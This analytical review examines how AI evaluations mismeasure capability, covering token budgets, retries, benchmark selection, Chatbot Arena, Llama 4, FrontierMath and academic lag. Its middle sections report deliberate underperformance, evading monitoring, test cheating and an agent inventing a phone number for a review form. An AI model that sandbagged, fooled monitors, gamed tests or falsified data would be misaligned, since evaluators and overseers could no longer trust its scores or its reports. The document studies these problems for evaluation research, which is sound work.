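Hacking tests give the clearest evidence that evaluators stop too early. McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data on 71 hacking exercises, in which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The data also cover The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and three of the five tested were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled, apparently because the later steps were too hard for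 it, and Claude Mythos Preview had leveled off near the top, although AISI had found an earlier version still improving at that limit.

Larger token budgets for these tests are not very expensive. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described a joint experiment with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At $10 each, five runs on all 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Cost becomes a problem as budgets keep growing, because success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget adds only about the same amount to the score.

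### How far behind a small budget leaves evaluators

AISI also calculated how its token budgets affect time horizons, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For one recent model, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on hacking exercises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year has been about 60% steeper, which would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. A sevenfold underestimate is 2.8 doublings, so by the lag formula, evaluators who stopped at 2.5 million tokens were about eight months behind. They were also falling further behind, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

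The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where a new model is most likely to outperform an old one.

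McFadyen and colleagues checked where the improvement between generations of models came from. On all six benchmarks they analyzed, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks, and on five they succeeded more consistently across repeated runs. Token savings appeared on only four. Measuring a newer model's gains therefore often requires a long run.

Larger token budgets don't always improve results. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and its time horizon barely changed. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organize scattered information, found no benefit from setting GPT-5.6 Terra to a higher reasoning effort. The mean score changed by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to 0.7), but the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, so this was a weak test of a larger budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its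 own work, such as by running code or trying out an attack, and least where feedback is weak or missing.

Models may also stop before their budget runs out. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), an experiment with 100 million tokens per task, dealt with this by resuming the session where the agent had stopped.

Many published tests leave out the budget, and a score means little without it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing center, has fixed both the scaffold and the token budget in its comparisons. This makes the comparisons fairer, but a single fixed budget cannot show whether the scores would have kept rising with a larger one.

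### Letting the model try again

In the AISI experiment, models also scored higher when they could submit more than one answer. The best submission beat the first by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, by about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by 10.4 on TerminalBench and by 6.4 on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain.

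This scoring is generous because a run counted as a success if *any* of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Whether such a gain counts as ability depends on who is using the model. An attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so repeated tries with feedback are a realistic test of hacking, but a patient asking for medical advice has no answer key. In *InfoOrgBench*, picking the best of three runs using the reference answers added 4.5 points. A majority vote among the same runs, which needs no answer key, added only 0.5 points for three times the tokens.

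### Training the model further

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so tests that use only prompts and scaffolds are a poor guide to the worst case. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it had the model trained to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The further-trained model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology.

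This is a much more serious attempt to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities than a test of the finished product, although OpenAI wanted to release the model and so had an interest in a low result. It also covers only the training methods and scaffolds of mid-2025, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back if someone finds better methods or scaffolds.

### When the tasks run out

Larger budgets can create the opposite problem. AISI writes that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models succeed so often on its hacking exercises that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The 14-hour figure for 50 million tokens is therefore rough. AISI knows that the limit and its simple scaffold both understate what the models can do, but keeps them so that it can still compare the models.

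In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that reached the top of its task range. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. METR added the model to its public chart on May 8, with a warning about measurements above 16 hours.

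The logistic curve that METR fits shows why five tasks are too few. If β is 1 and all five tasks take 16 hours, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 2.8 of them on average, and a model with a 60-hour horizon would complete 3.9. Tripling the horizon adds only about one success, which a lucky run or a broken task could also add. Running each task six times helps less than it might seem to, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time.

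METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's Joel Becker thought adding or removing one task might have moved that estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR could still recognize a model that was far ahead of the others, but it couldn't tell how far ahead the model was.

Longer tasks would fix this, but they are hard to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee thinks recruiting them would be harder than paying them, since many would have to quit their jobs.

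A new set of tasks can also change how far apart models appear to be. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and its enlarged suite. A model that was one doubling ahead of another on the old suite was about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The enlarged suite therefore made progress look faster, even though the models were the same. This is a rough estimate from only seven models, but it matters beyond METR because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample of the public record came from METR's current suite.

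### Abilities that a model hides

A bigger budget won't help if the model is deliberately doing badly. To test whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability, researchers have trained models to underperform under certain conditions and then tried to restore their performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the full ability back.

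AISI later made the exercise blind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training restored the full performance of the underperforming models, sometimes after a single correct demonstration, while prompting alone was unreliable. But training also improved some of the other models, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

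This is more encouraging for a safety decision than it sounds, because evaluators who only want to know what a model can do don't need to know why it did badly at first. But they do need permission to train the model and a correct demonstration, which may be difficult to produce for tasks at the edge of human ability. It was also the researchers who had hidden the abilities, and a model that learned to underperform in some other way might be harder to fix.

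Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR some added confidence in this conclusion.

A year later this kind of evidence was weaker. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also generated remarks about being in a test much more often than its predecessor did. Transformer, a publication that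 covers AI, reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded its own tests were of limited use for this reason.

### Scores that are too high

Test results can also overstate a model's ability. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests METR would score it on.

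METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top and bottom rows are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 400 days of progress at METR's estimate of the recent rate. The standard method's estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all of the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

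Errors in a test can also distort its scores. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, contain mistakes. A model that scored much above 93% would have to be giving wrong answers that matched the answer key.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks tend to both overstate and understate what models can do. A task specified precisely enough for software to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train on, which raises scores even if the exact questions never leak. An agent may also fail a task it could have done because it ran into a CAPTCHA, a usage limit or a faulty button, which lowers scores. These errors won't generally cancel out, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone which is larger.

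Their alternative is the open-world evaluation, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in the real world, and researchers read its logs instead of computing an average score. People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability under test. For their first attempt, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included signing the app, writing a privacy policy and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it could no longer find some credentials it had stored.

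The logs contained details that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form and, partway through, changed its approach to use fewer tokens without being asked. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Someone who saw only the total would have badly overestimated the cost of producing an app this way. Four weeks before publishing, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

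An open-world evaluation is good at showing that something is possible, which is what an early warning requires. It is much worse at ranking models or measuring reliability, because researchers usually run it only once or a few times, and luck can affect the result more than the difference between two agents does. The interventions also make it harder to tell how much of the work the agent did, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording each one and releasing the logs so that others can judge.

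## Evidence of selection in public benchmark scores

Developers can raise a public score without better elicitation or a matching gain in ability. They can test many variants and publish only the best score, train the model toward the test, or choose which benchmarks and settings to report.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model that are all equally good, and each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54*s* above the variants' true level. If *s* is 10 points, the developer gains about 15 points by publishing only the highest score.

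| Equal variants tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 20 | 1.87*s* |
| 27 | 2.00*s* |
| 50 | 2.25*s* |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 0.71*s*. Using four times as many questions or votes halves *s*, which also halves the gain.

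In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of *q* and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the best of ten should beat the average by 1.54 × √(s² + q²), and luck accounts for a share s² / (s² + q²) of that lead. With *s* at 5 points and *q* at 15, the lead is about 24 points. About 2 of those points are luck, and the other 22 are a real advantage on that test, which may not carry over to other tests.

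### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from pairwise results. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

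Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the leaderboard using records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the operators let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and keep the scores private. In about 5,800 battles they scraped between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard.

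Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles. They had a stake in the outcome, but the operators did not dispute the count of 27 in their reply.

The paper's estimate of the benefit is less reliable. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the table above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

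Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, *s* is about 11 and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. The gap between the two 32B versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did like one more than the other.

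Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They said they had helped Cohere itself evaluate nine unreleased models. Their own simulation put the gain from selection at only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers' result depended entirely on a spread they chose, and that they confused luck with real differences between variants. It argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The effect of luck also fades as the released model collects new votes.

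The operators have the better argument about luck. An 11-point gain from 50 variants implies an *s* of about 5, at which Meta's 27 variants would have added about 10 points. Even with the *s* of 11 from Cohere's experiment, they would have added 22 points, which raises a 50% win rate to about 53%. If all 3,000 votes in the operators' simulation came before release, another 2,000 votes after release would reduce the 11-point gain to about 7.

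The reply is weaker when the variants really differ. A variant that wins because voters like its style does perform better on Chatbot Arena, but it may be no better elsewhere. New votes from the same kind of people won't remove that advantage. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first response didn't address the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only one. The operators had said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, but a company can satisfy that rule by releasing its highest-scoring variant.

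Arena promised that when more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by capping private variants at perhaps three per provider and permanently publishing every score. Publishing every score would help more than the cap, since anyone who can see all 27 scores can correct for the selection themselves.

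### Llama 4

Meta had already shown that the operators' rule could fail outright. On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. A week later that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that score differences between models are often marginal.

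Meta had disclosed part of this by including "Experimental" in the model's name on the leaderboard, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta did not tell readers that the score belonged to a model they could not download. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and said they were updating their policies. By September, the operators were using the name LMArena, and their policy restricted the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

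Critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI group, called this "simply not true" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to implementations that still needed fixing.

Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup, after a falling-out over the company's direction. He may not have seen any of this first-hand, since he had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. Still, his account fits Meta's own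 announcement, and it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a team can pick a different model for each benchmark without training on any of the questions.

Llama 4 is a well-documented case of strategic manipulation through selective reporting. Whether it was also deception depends on how much weight one gives to the word "experimental". Luck can have played only a small part, since Meta built the two versions to behave differently.

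### Training toward the test

Nobody has shown that Meta trained on test questions, but a developer can gain a lot from training on material that merely resembles them. Chatbot Arena supplies plenty of this material, because each battle sends the user's prompt to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%. A company that enters more variants receives more prompts. Some of those prompts are used again, and 7.3% of the ones from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

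Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix, to measure how much that data helps. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check general ability.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
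|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score slipped slightly. The paper's much-quoted 112% gain is this relative rise in win rate, not a rise in leaderboard score. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point to ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as its prompts.

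MMLU is not an ideal check either, because training on real conversations could make a model more helpful in ways that a multiple-choice test misses. Still, the experiment shows that training can change a model's score on one test a great deal and leave its score on another almost unchanged. Companies have an obvious incentive to use their Arena data this way, but whether any did is a guess.

Contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, is the extreme case. If a model can answer 60% of a test without memorization and has memorized the answers to a random tenth of it, it will score 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. Readers can't tell from the score alone that the extra four points came from memorization.

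Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat contamination and deliberate optimization as a bias in the score, separate from random noise. Collecting more answers will average out noise but not this kind of bias. In their model, exposure also makes a question less useful for telling models apart. The question's value is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is its difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, from 0 to 1, is how far developers or models have come to know it in advance. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability. A question with a *z* of 0.5 is worth half as much as a fresh one of equal difficulty.

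Esposito and Zhang expect hard questions to be less affected by contamination, because specialists write them under controlled conditions and they rarely circulate on the web. That is reasonable for accidental leaks, but these safeguards don't help when a developer has paid for the questions.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that Epoch AI created to test leading models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, while the previous best was 2.0%. Outsiders then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known OpenAI was involved, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch had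 made mistakes.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, which was still unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score.

Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that brought the arrangement to light, told Epoch AI to get that in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, who led the project at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the held-out questions.

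OpenAI's denial covers more than the verbal agreement did. A company could keep the problems out of its training data and still use them to choose between versions of a model. That would be another case of picking the best of many, and outsiders could not tell how many versions the company had tried. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to choose between versions.

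Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that a deal like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong. Access gives a developer an opportunity to cheat, and the sensible response is to put more weight on questions the developer has never had. Branford and Kraft also concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

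### Looking for gaming across many benchmarks

Individual scandals can't show how common the problem is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, looks for a pattern across the industry. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its five authors, and its models are in the data.

The paper models each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

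where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If developers game the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more able on those than on benchmarks that developers ignore.

Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight companies had publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that covered the most models. They estimated each model's ability once from each group. To put both estimates on one scale, they had to include one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different choices of that benchmark.

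On average, models came out 0.12 units more able on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units per year it is closer to 80 days. They then split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark, to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, all above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, so they found no significant evidence of gaming.

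They don't report the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), but their p-values allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. A real gap of 0.12 would then reach significance only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detection, the gap would need to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed inflation worth several months of progress.

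The test would also have trouble detecting inflation that affects all models alike, because the fit estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. Suppose every developer trains toward a benchmark and every model gains the equivalent of 0.3 units on it. The fit can lower its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty by 0.3 and leave its estimates of the models' abilities unchanged. The test can detect uneven inflation, such as when only some developers game a benchmark, but averaging over all the models makes even that harder to detect.

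The choice of data also made gaming harder to find. Ho and colleagues favored models that developers had not heavily optimized for one benchmark, which is sensible when measuring general ability but leaves out models likely to have been gamed. The labels are also imprecise, because a company may report a score on a benchmark it never trained toward, or train toward one it never reports.

Ho and colleagues also report what they call weak evidence that companies optimize their models for different skills. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than the fit predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. GeoBench is on the list of unreported benchmarks, so Google had little to gain from gaming it, and the simplest explanation is that the two companies built models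 with different strengths. A company that advertises only scores from its model's strong areas will make the model look better overall than it is, even if each score is accurate.

### Reported scores against independent ones

Rerunning a developer's test is a more direct check for selection, as the Llama 4 episode showed. But token budgets and scaffolds also affect scores, so a lower score on the rerun is weak evidence of selection unless the model, settings and questions were the same.

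A 2026 comparison between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores doesn't meet those conditions. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge whether its progress is speeding up. Some observers suspect that its figures run higher than Epoch AI's because Anthropic optimizes more for its internal benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result for Claude Mythos Preview. But he reportedly had an AI model do the conversion, and his value for the older Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one.

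Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so the two indexes are not directly comparable, and their units are arbitrary. A constant difference between them would therefore not be evidence that Anthropic's index is inflated. A difference that grew with each new model would be more suspicious, although it could also arise if Anthropic's models were improving fastest at the skills its internal benchmarks cover. The claim of inflation remains unproven.

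### From inflated scores to hidden abilities

At least a few large companies routinely tested many private variants in early 2025, and Arena's policy still allowed this after the dispute. Luck probably gave the heaviest user a small gain of 10 to 20 points. The ArenaHard experiment suggests that tuning a model for one test can raise its score on that test by far more. Across many benchmarks, the best available estimate of the inflation is under three months of progress, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero or half a year. Llama 4 is the only case in which a senior insider has said that the results were fudged.

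This is weak evidence about whether developers understate dangerous abilities. It confirms that a company under commercial pressure may choose its results to suit its interests. But a company that inflates its chatbot ranking won't necessarily understate its score on a hacking test, where its incentives are different.

Understating an ability also leaves fewer traces than overstating it. Meta had to enter 27 variants on a public website, where outsiders could count them. A developer that wants a low score on a hacking test can stop improving the scaffold, and nothing appears in public. Outsiders can rerun a chatbot ranking on any released model, but to test a dangerous ability they may need private test material and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

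Epoch AI's null result is not reassuring either. According to the paper's list and dates, the nine reported benchmarks include Cybench, a test of hacking skill, as well as tests of programming and mathematics. If a company had held down its Cybench score while inflating the others, the two distortions would have partly canceled out in the average.

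## How far published studies trail the newest models

Academics who test AI models usually have no product to sell, but their results reach readers late. Running a study, writing it up and getting it through peer review can take a year or more, and by then companies have released better models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the academic literature trails the newest models.

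Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the ECI of the best model tested with that of the best model available to the public at the time of the test.

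The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of papers had no gap because they tested the best public model. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the median gap was 94 points, which means voters would prefer the best public model in about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year during this period, so 10.45 points is about ten months of progress. Epoch AI has measured a faster rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, 10.45 points is closer to nine months. These figures exclude any stronger models that companies had not released.

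The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, though not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onward. The 2024 dip probably happened because GPT-4 stayed near the top for about a year, so papers that tested it were still nearly up to date.

### The missing test dates

These results depend on when each test took place, but only 18.4% of the 4,766 full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor obtained stated a date. Where they had no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. About 94% of the test dates behind the main result are assumptions of this kind.

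The gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Suppose a paper published on October 1, 2025 tested o1-mini, which has an ECI of 136.6. If the researchers ran the test that same day, the best public model was GPT-5, at 150, and the gap is 13.4 points. If they ran it 180 days earlier, the best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, and the gap is 8 points. If they ran it a year before publication, o1-mini was itself the best public model, and there is no gap.

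Gringras and Salahshoor recalculated their results with different assumptions:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main result) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52, about a third of the main result. The bottom row of the table, which assumes a one-year delay, is close to that figure, so real delays may be closer to a year than to six months. But that row is probably too low. For 5,359 papers, going back a full year gave a date before the model existed, so the rule moved the test to the model's release day, when it compares best with its rivals.

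The papers that state a date may also differ from the rest. Among medical papers, 28% state one, compared with 6% of coding papers. The papers with full texts are more often from 2023 and 2024. A sample with many papers from 2024 would have a small gap even if every assumed date were right. Researchers who record the date may be more careful and more likely to choose a strong model.

The top row of the table may be the most useful to readers. It shows roughly the gap on the day of publication, so it hardly depends on the missing dates. When a typical paper came out, the best public model was almost 15 points ahead of the one tested in the paper, or about 14 months of progress. Without the missing dates, it is uncertain how much of that gap already existed when the researchers ran their tests.

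### Older models, cheaper siblings and unstated settings

Some papers trail the newest models because they tested an old model, and others because they tested a cheaper sibling of a better one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers where the tested model had a stronger sibling that was already public and was released within 90 days of it. The median difference in score between the two models was 12.63 points, which had to be positive because they counted only papers where a higher-scoring sibling existed. The median difference was zero on another scale, the Artificial Analysis index.

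A cheaper model can still be a sensible choice for a study, as long as the authors make clear which model they tested, because many people use small models. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, data from the software company Vercel show developers adopting new models within days. Yet Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 and the older Haiku 4.5 were both more widely used than its much stronger Opus 5.5.

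Researchers often don't specify which model version they tested. In 1,897 papers, the main model is identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, and the assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Excluding every paper with an unversioned "ChatGPT" lowers the median gap to 7.49 points. Assuming that these papers used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21, but this understates the gap because many researchers were still using older models.

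Each paper's main model was also hard to identify. Two people checked a sample of the AI model's work, and they agreed on the main model in only 72% of the papers they both included. The audit's protocol required Gringras and Salahshoor to stop at that level of agreement, and they admit they did not. Still, the median gap is 10.45 using the strongest model in every paper and 14.01 using the weakest, so the disagreement does not account for the gap.

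Test settings are a separate problem that the ECI gap does not include. Among 524 full texts on reasoning models, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. Where the model could use tools, only 5.6% report whether it had any. These figures show how little readers know about the tests, but they don't show that the tests were run badly, because researchers may have chosen good settings without reporting them.

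Gringras and Salahshoor calculate how small handicaps could compound. If a model is tested under nine unfavorable settings and each preserves 95% of its performance, it keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, it keeps 39%. In their example on the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to a hypothetical 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and even those involve changes of model.

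Multiplying the factors is valid only if each setting reduces performance by the same proportion regardless of the others, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is doubtful. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its performance without its scaffold and 90% without its tools. Multiplying gives 81% without both, but if the tools only work through the scaffold, removing the scaffold also removes the tools, and the true figure is 90%. Multiplying can also underestimate the loss. If long reasoning can make up for a poor scaffold, losing either long reasoning or a good scaffold may do little harm, while losing both does a lot.

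### Slow publication, cost or choice

Gringras and Salahshoor use "capability misrepresentation" in the audit's subtitle to mean that papers' claims go beyond what their authors tested. They did not study motives and do not accuse anyone of bad faith. Cost is one innocent explanation, since a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

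If researchers were picking weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should trail the best models by more than papers with positive ones. Across the whole sample, the difference in gaps was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. Negative papers trailed by slightly more in journals and slightly less among preprints, which authors post before peer review. This evidence is only indirect, but it doesn't support the idea of widespread manipulation.

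Slow publication probably explains some of the gap. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. The true difference may be smaller, because Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the same 180-day delay for both, and preprints usually appear sooner. They also warn against subtracting a typical peer-review delay from the overall gap to see what is left.

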